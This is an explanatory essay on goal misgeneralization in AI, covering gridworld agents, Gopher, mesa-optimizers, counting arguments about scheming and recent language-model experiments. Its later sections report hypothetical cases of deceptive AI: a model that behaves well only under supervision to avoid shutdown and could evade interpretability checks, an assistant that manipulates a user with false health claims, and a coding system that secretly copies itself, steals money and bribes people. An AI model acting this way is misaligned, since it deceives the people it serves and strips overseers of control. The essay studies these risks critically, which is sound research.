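Shah and colleagues also test these definitions in Monster Gridworld, where an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it without a shield. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that runs into a shielded agent disappears along with the shield. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were almost always worth having. In 200-step test episodes, the monsters were often all gone after the early part, but this agent kept gathering shields. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour lay between the intended goal and a pure preference for shields. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to remove the problem.

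In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns continuously, with no separate test phase. As it got better at chopping, it caused a distribution shift by cutting down every tree in most copies of the environment. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never came back.

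The third case is Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

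When InstructGPT gives advice on shoplifting, the doubt is about the feedback it was trained on, not its competence. One way to settle it is to ask how the raters would have scored a polite refusal. The advice is goal misgeneralization if they would have preferred the refusal, and specification gaming if they would have preferred the advice. Neither label fits well if the raters would have disagreed with each other. The classification therefore depends on ratings that nobody may ever have given, and these will be harder to work out for more complex systems.

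### The objection that these are failures of capability

In a forum discussion of these examples, one commenter objected that they look like failures of capability. On this view, the agent in the monster example predictably fails because it can't learn from the monsters' disappearance. The tree-chopping agent can learn and eventually succeeds, but the commenter argued that a more intelligent agent would have foreseen the shortage. The commenter also found it awkward to speak of a language model's goals and attributed Gopher's error to faulty pattern-matching.

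The definitions work well for Monster Gridworld. An agent that can't learn after training can still have every skill the situation requires. The Monster Gridworld agent could move around, dodge monsters and pick up apples, and the intended behaviour required only that it prioritise apples once the monsters had gone.

The tree-chopping agent is a weaker example. Leaving a tree alone takes no skill, but knowing when to leave it requires understanding how trees grow back, and the agent had little experience of scarcity when it began to clear the land. It learned restraint only after a long period of near-zero reward, which hardly counts as quick tuning. A similar doubt applies to the agent that followed the anti-expert. It was supposed to abandon a bad guide and find the order by trial and error. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another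 agent, but neither shows that it could explore effectively on its own.

Gopher could do the arithmetic, since it gave the right answer immediately after its unnecessary question. The commenter's objection is more convincing here as a doubt about whether Gopher had a goal. In all ten examples in the prompt, a question came before the answer, and copying that pattern would produce the same behaviour.

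One can redescribe any wrong priority as an inability to recognise the situation, and any blunder as the successful pursuit of a strange goal. Suppose a robot plans by searching through possible actions and does badly in a new environment because the search is too hard. An observer could infer a goal that its clumsy movements serve perfectly, but if the robot succeeds when given a longer search, it did not have that goal. How a system behaves with more skill or computing time is therefore better evidence than the failure alone.

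A wrong goal and a missing capability can have a common cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets for themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. Judging a target correctly is a capability, because the agent must understand what it can do. An agent that judges badly may also choose the wrong target, so better judgement reduces both kinds of failure.

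### Whether a classifier has a goal

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization is broad enough to cover image classifiers. A little extra training could plausibly have taught the snow-detecting classifier to detect wolves, so by this definition it misgeneralized its goal. The definition is this broad because Shah and colleagues treat a goal as a way of describing behaviour, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. This breadth makes goal misgeneralization hard to distinguish from shortcut learning in general.

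Langosco and colleagues restrict their definition to reinforcement learning for a related reason. There, capability roughly means understanding how the environment works, and a goal roughly means understanding what earns reward. This separation is hard to make for a classifier, which only outputs a label. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model may learn to report whether the code works or to predict what the engineer would say. It might then approve a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to spot. The model has the wrong goal if it detected the fault internally, but it may simply lack the skill if it didn't, and the label is the same in both cases.

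Classifiers also fail in ways that resemble competence. Geirhos and colleagues note that image networks confidently recognise guitars in abstract patterns, and conclude that these networks do generalise, but not in the intended direction. A shortcut can even make a classifier worse than chance, for example if it identifies wolves by snow and most of the test pictures show huskies in snow and wolves on grass. Therefore, neither systematic errors nor a score below chance is enough to show that a system is pursuing a goal. The agents, unlike the classifiers, take a series of actions that bring about an outcome and adjust to obstacles on the way.

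Geirhos and colleagues argue that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain what it does. They call this rule "Morgan's Canon for machine learning", after the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who advised in 1903 against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. They illustrate the danger with rats that seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour but were smelling the paint.

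By this standard, we can explain Gopher's question and the snow detector without a goal, and "follow the bot" may be little more than a rule for moving towards whatever the bot is doing. The comparison of agents with devices applies a similar standard numerically, by testing whether a goal explains the path better than a fixed response does. Shah and colleagues do not violate the standard when they call a behaviour consistent with a goal, because they claim nothing about what happens inside the system. But concluding that the system plans or would resist correction requires evidence beyond the fact that a goal describes its behaviour well.

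### Measuring the difference in language models

Testing the skills separately gives better evidence than watching the whole task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a study that Shah co-wrote, object that earlier measures, including the comparison of agents with devices, do not isolate goal-directedness from capability. A clumsy agent with a clear goal, for instance, could look like a device. They instead measure how far a model uses the capabilities it has:

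goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its capabilities allow − random score)

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" gave language models tasks with simulated blocks, such as building the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements of the blocks. It first tested how accurately each model could measure a single block, and calculated from this how tall a tower the model should be able to build. If random choice gives 15 centimetres on average, full use of the model's skill would give 18, and the model builds 16.5, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieved half of the possible gain over random choice. Most of the models tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because the models took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

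The method can show that a model had a skill and did not use it. Shah and colleagues' definition requires this, but they mostly rely on inspection to establish it in their examples. However, the method only measures how strongly a model pursues one given goal, so a low score could mean that the model was pursuing something else or that it was not pursuing anything very hard.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's errors are consistent. They ran models on the same task at least 30 times and divided the total error into bias, the error of the average response, and variance, the scatter around that average. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about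 as inconsistent or more so on the hardest ones, although that last trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues interpret errors with high bias as consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. Low bias is evidence against a stable wrong goal. But an incapable system can also fail in the same way every time, as an agent does if it always gets stuck in the same corner, so high bias does not establish that a system has a wrong goal. Their tasks also did not set a proxy goal against the intended one, so the results are better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about what happens when two goals conflict.

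### Why better planning can make things worse

The boundary between the two failures is unclear in several of these cases, but it matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains the two failures with an agent that plans using two learned models. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reward model predicts the reward for each state. The agent predicts where many sequences of actions would lead and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. PlaNet, an existing agent, works this way.

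If the transition model is poor, the agent misjudges what its actions will do, and improving that model should make it more competent. But if the reward model is biased, a better transition model helps the agent reach the wrong outcome. Suppose a mouse in a maze plans this way, and its reward model assigns a high value to the top right corner instead of to the cheese. While its predictions are poor, it wanders and sometimes finds the cheese by accident. Once they become accurate, it takes the shortest path to the corner, so it finds the cheese less often and its score falls.

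A developer who saw only the low score might try to improve the agent's general skills, which would help if the agent lacked a capability but could do harm here. The example is unusually clear because the agent has a separate component for each kind of error. Most agents in the experiments lack this division, so a developer would first have to find out whether any part of the network functions as the reward model.

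## From learned proxies to mesa-optimizers and advanced AI

A planning agent such as PlaNet searches through possible actions because its designers built it to. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what would follow if a network learned to search without anyone intending it. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through options, such as plans or outputs, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimizer in this sense because it searches for network parameters that score well on the training objective. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

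Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to give good results in training. In one example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that aimed for anything red would do equally well in these mazes, but in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would go to the red objects. A mesa-optimizer is "pseudo-aligned" if its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not in every future situation. Alignment researchers call this proxy alignment when the learned objective is a proxy, as redness is here.

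### Why neither idea implies the other

The agent that goes to red objects also misgeneralizes its goal, but it is a mesa-optimizer only if its network searches for ways to reach a goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle although only its designer searched for a way to do that. Training might similarly leave an agent with a rule such as "turn towards red", which involves no search but would still fail in the maze with blue doors. Goal misgeneralization can therefore occur without mesa-optimization. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and a learned habit of moving right and dodging obstacles could explain what their CoinRun agent did.

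Conversely, a mesa-optimizer may have the intended objective and plan routes to doors of any colour. It could still pursue that objective in a harmful way. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a prediction system that makes self-fulfilling prophecies. They add that a mesa-optimizer might deceive people or seek power even in the situations it trained on, whereas goal misgeneralization requires a distribution shift.

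Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization in which the learned model searches with an explicit objective. This description fits only mesa-optimizers whose objective is wrong.

The terms for this concern have changed. Public discussions of it go back at least to 2016, and some used the phrase "optimization daemons", which Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace because it made the systems sound like people. Hubinger later used "objective robustness failure" for a system that stays capable but pursues the wrong objective, and Langosco and colleagues adopted that term in an early version of their paper. They then switched to Shah and colleagues' term, "goal misgeneralization", partly to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards.

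The term "inner alignment" has also become broader. It originally meant closing the gap between the training objective and the mesa-objective, so the problem arose only if there was a mesa-optimizer. Shah and colleagues apply the term to any learned system whose behaviour departs from a correct training objective. Anyone who cites CoinRun as evidence of inner misalignment in the original sense therefore assumes that the agent performs an internal search.

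Even a system that does search may not pursue its internal objective very far. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. However many plans it considers, they expect it to find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but not to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training would give blackmail an extreme score. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. The hospital example is less reassuring about agents that judge plans by their predicted consequences, since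 such an agent could rate blackmail highly for preventing lawsuits.

### The extrapolation to advanced AI

Shah and colleagues extend the argument to advanced AI by comparing two imaginary systems, both very knowledgeable and intelligent. The intended model does its task as its designers want. The deceptive model has some other goal, but it knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. Their argument has three premises:

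1. The two models behave in exactly the same way during training.
2. Training feedback depends only on behaviour, so even perfectly correct feedback cannot favour the intended model.
3. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal could subvert human oversight and cause a catastrophe.

If these claims are true, correct feedback isn't enough to rule out a catastrophe. But they don't show that a catastrophe is likely, because they don't establish which of the two models training would produce.

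Moving the coin was enough to separate the two goals in CoinRun. The deceptive model, however, behaves well whenever it expects supervision, so more varied training would expose its goal only if it failed to recognise that it was in training. Hiding a goal this way requires the model to understand its own situation, which none of the game agents does. The argument also assumes that feedback depends only on outputs. Shah and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to detect when a model's internal computation encodes the knowledge that its actions are unwanted, although training against such tools might produce a model that evades them too.

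In a less exotic hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. It may have acquired the goal of booking restaurants instead of arranging meetings where she prefers. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, the assistant tells her how much she would enjoy the curry at a noodle restaurant and falsely assures her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. It knows what she wants, but it uses this knowledge to change her mind. Understanding a person's preferences is a capability, and a system can have it without the goal of satisfying them. Because the example is hypothetical, it shows only that this is possible.

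The absence of a pandemic was a "fixed" feature of the assistant's training, meaning one that never varied. Shah and colleagues note that training always has many such features, including the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries. They worry that a change in one could make a few AI systems fail, which would change the world further and make other systems fail.

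Shah and colleagues' most extreme story is about a programming system whose goal is to get humans to click "merge", the button that accepts its code. At first, the best way to do this is to write useful code. Once the system understands that it is a neural network under human supervision, it secretly copies itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. They consider this story quite implausible as written, but know of no concrete technical reason why such a catastrophe could not happen.

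### Examples designed to fail

The risk depends on how often training produces proxy goals, and the published cases provide little evidence about that. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization. Members of the team explained in a forum post that the agent in Monster Gridworld at first ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so they made the monsters faster. They also tested whether a language model that summarised news articles would invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour seemed strange rather than competent, so they left this case out of the paper. The agent that followed the anti-expert needed no such adjustments.

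One reader concluded that most systems don't stay this competent when they misgeneralize. A member of the team agreed about the systems of the time but expected this to change as systems became more general and competent. The reply is plausible about competence, because a more capable system is less likely to get stuck or act at random in a new situation. But it gives no reason to expect wrong goals more often, since a more capable system may also be better at learning the intended goal. Shah and colleagues propose measuring goal misgeneralization directly, by varying the features that were fixed in training and recording what fraction of them lead to it.

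### Counting the goals that fit

Some researchers have tried to estimate the risk without such measurements. In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith discussed scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. One argument in the report is that a system needs a fairly specific goal to behave well without scheming, whereas almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to behave well. On this argument, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

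Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit every training example is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Nearly all functions that fit the training data give wrong answers on new problems, yet trained networks do generalise. Networks can represent the bad functions too, since researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a mistake to treat every solution as equally probable.

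*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, illustrates the same mistake with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose two random endpoints, 1/2 if you choose a random midpoint along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose a random midpoint anywhere in the circle. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord, and a "random goal" is likewise undefined until someone specifies how to choose the goal.

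A later commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cited the CoinRun result that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but the agents mostly learned to collect the coin. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, replied that a schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so the training data could not rule out any of these goals. CoinRun agents are far from capable of scheming, so on this view their results do not settle the matter. Byrnes also accepted that counting provides negligible evidence if there is another reason to think scheming is not a realistic possibility.

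Another reply dropped the assumption that all goals are equally probable, but argued that unintended goals would still be far more probable in total than intended ones under any reasonable estimate of what networks tend to learn. The commenter who had cited CoinRun asked why this argument would not also rule out image classifiers, or assistants that are trained on English instructions but follow instructions in other languages.

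The claim that unintended goals dominate is a judgement about inductive bias, since nobody in this exchange calculated the weights for a real network. The successes of deep learning do not refute it. The addition networks faced new problems of the same kind as their training problems, and a network can pass that test by using a shortcut, as the one that classified stars and moons by location did. The 2% remedy also required the experimenters to know which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that designers often fail to include the relevant variation even for image classifiers, and that foreseeing which fixed features of the world will change seems even harder.

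Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming is not enough to justify such a low figure, so it must depend on their other claims. One is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little in response to small changes in input, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues.

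### Evidence from language models

The game agents started with random parameters and learned from rewards in a single game. Language models are trained on large amounts of text before any reward training, so they may already represent what people want fairly well. This could make the intended goal easier to learn, but a pretrained model can also produce many other patterns of behaviour, and reward training might strengthen the wrong one.

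Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models that fail in this way. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they carried the label A and refused if they carried the label B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The model then answered as each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on questions with label A raised its accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on those with label B fell from 40% to zero because the model now almost always answered as Alice. It could still answer the questions, which were the same under both labels, since its 63% with label A was close to the original model's 65%.

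They also analysed an idealised model that mixes several fixed policies, where training changes only the weight wᵢ of each. Let r̄ be the average reward of the whole mixture, and suppose that policies 1 and 2 both earn the highest possible reward, r*. If the weights are a softmax of adjustable parameters, gradient ascent on the average reward gives

d/dt ln(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r* − r̄)

This is positive if policy 1 starts with more weight and the mixture still contains worse policies. Training therefore widens the lead of whichever policy started out more probable, even though both earn the same reward. If language models behave like such mixtures, pretraining could determine whether a model ends up with an intended goal or a proxy that earns the same reward.

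In another experiment, each question carried a year label, and each of three policies refused all questions after its own cutoff year. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 inevitably stayed at zero because none of the policies answered questions labeled 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues present their models as existence proofs and do not expect them to closely resemble natural failures.

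Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematical questions whose correct answer was always option A. They did not teach the models to favour A beforehand. Despite the paper's title, this was not reward hacking, because every rewarded answer was correct. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers in random positions. Llama 3.1 8B got 31% right and chose A 94% of the time. After training with shuffled answers instead, the same model got 82% right and chose A 26% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, but size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the larger models.

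Some of the models could still solve the problems. In one case, Qwen2.5 3B correctly calculated a price difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, and then chose A. Its reasoning supported the correct answer but its final choice was wrong in about 66% of cases, as judged by another language model, compared with 6% after training with shuffled answers. Under a stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, the figures were 19% and zero.

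These models kept a capability without using it, but "choose A" is more a fixed response than a goal. When asked about careers, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose to earn money by killing people in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B, so it had learned to prefer a position regardless of content. The training procedure may have encouraged this, because the models learned first to answer with only a letter, then to answer before reasoning, and finally to reason before answering.

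The shortcut was also hard to remove completely. Mishra and colleagues gave the models 200 more training steps with shuffled answers. Some recovered, but in two of its three training runs, Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects. A developer who checked only accuracy on mathematics could miss this.

Brown and Young found a related effect in their maze agents, which, like language models, were trained in stages. They gave 96 of their 108 agents a second round of training. If the objects in the two rounds shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued that feature more, and the second object's other feature much less, than they would have without the overlap. Reversing the order of the rounds could change an agent's final preferences considerably. A simple model with a few variables predicted these preferences well from the training history, so developers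 might eventually predict some cases of goal misgeneralization. But the agents' preferences were between coloured shapes, and it is unknown whether the method would work for language models.

A language model that misbehaves in many situations may not have a single proxy goal. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied three larger models after training them on narrow datasets such as bad medical advice, which can cause misbehaviour on unrelated topics. They asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most of the retrained models gave many different answers and often did not name their real developer, which Tagade and colleagues interpret as a destabilised character rather than a coherent new one. A model's answers about its identity are weak evidence about its goals, and the training data was often harmful in itself, so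 these are not clear cases of goal misgeneralization. But the results are a reason not to assume that a misbehaving language model is pursuing one stable goal, as the mouse did when it headed for the corner.
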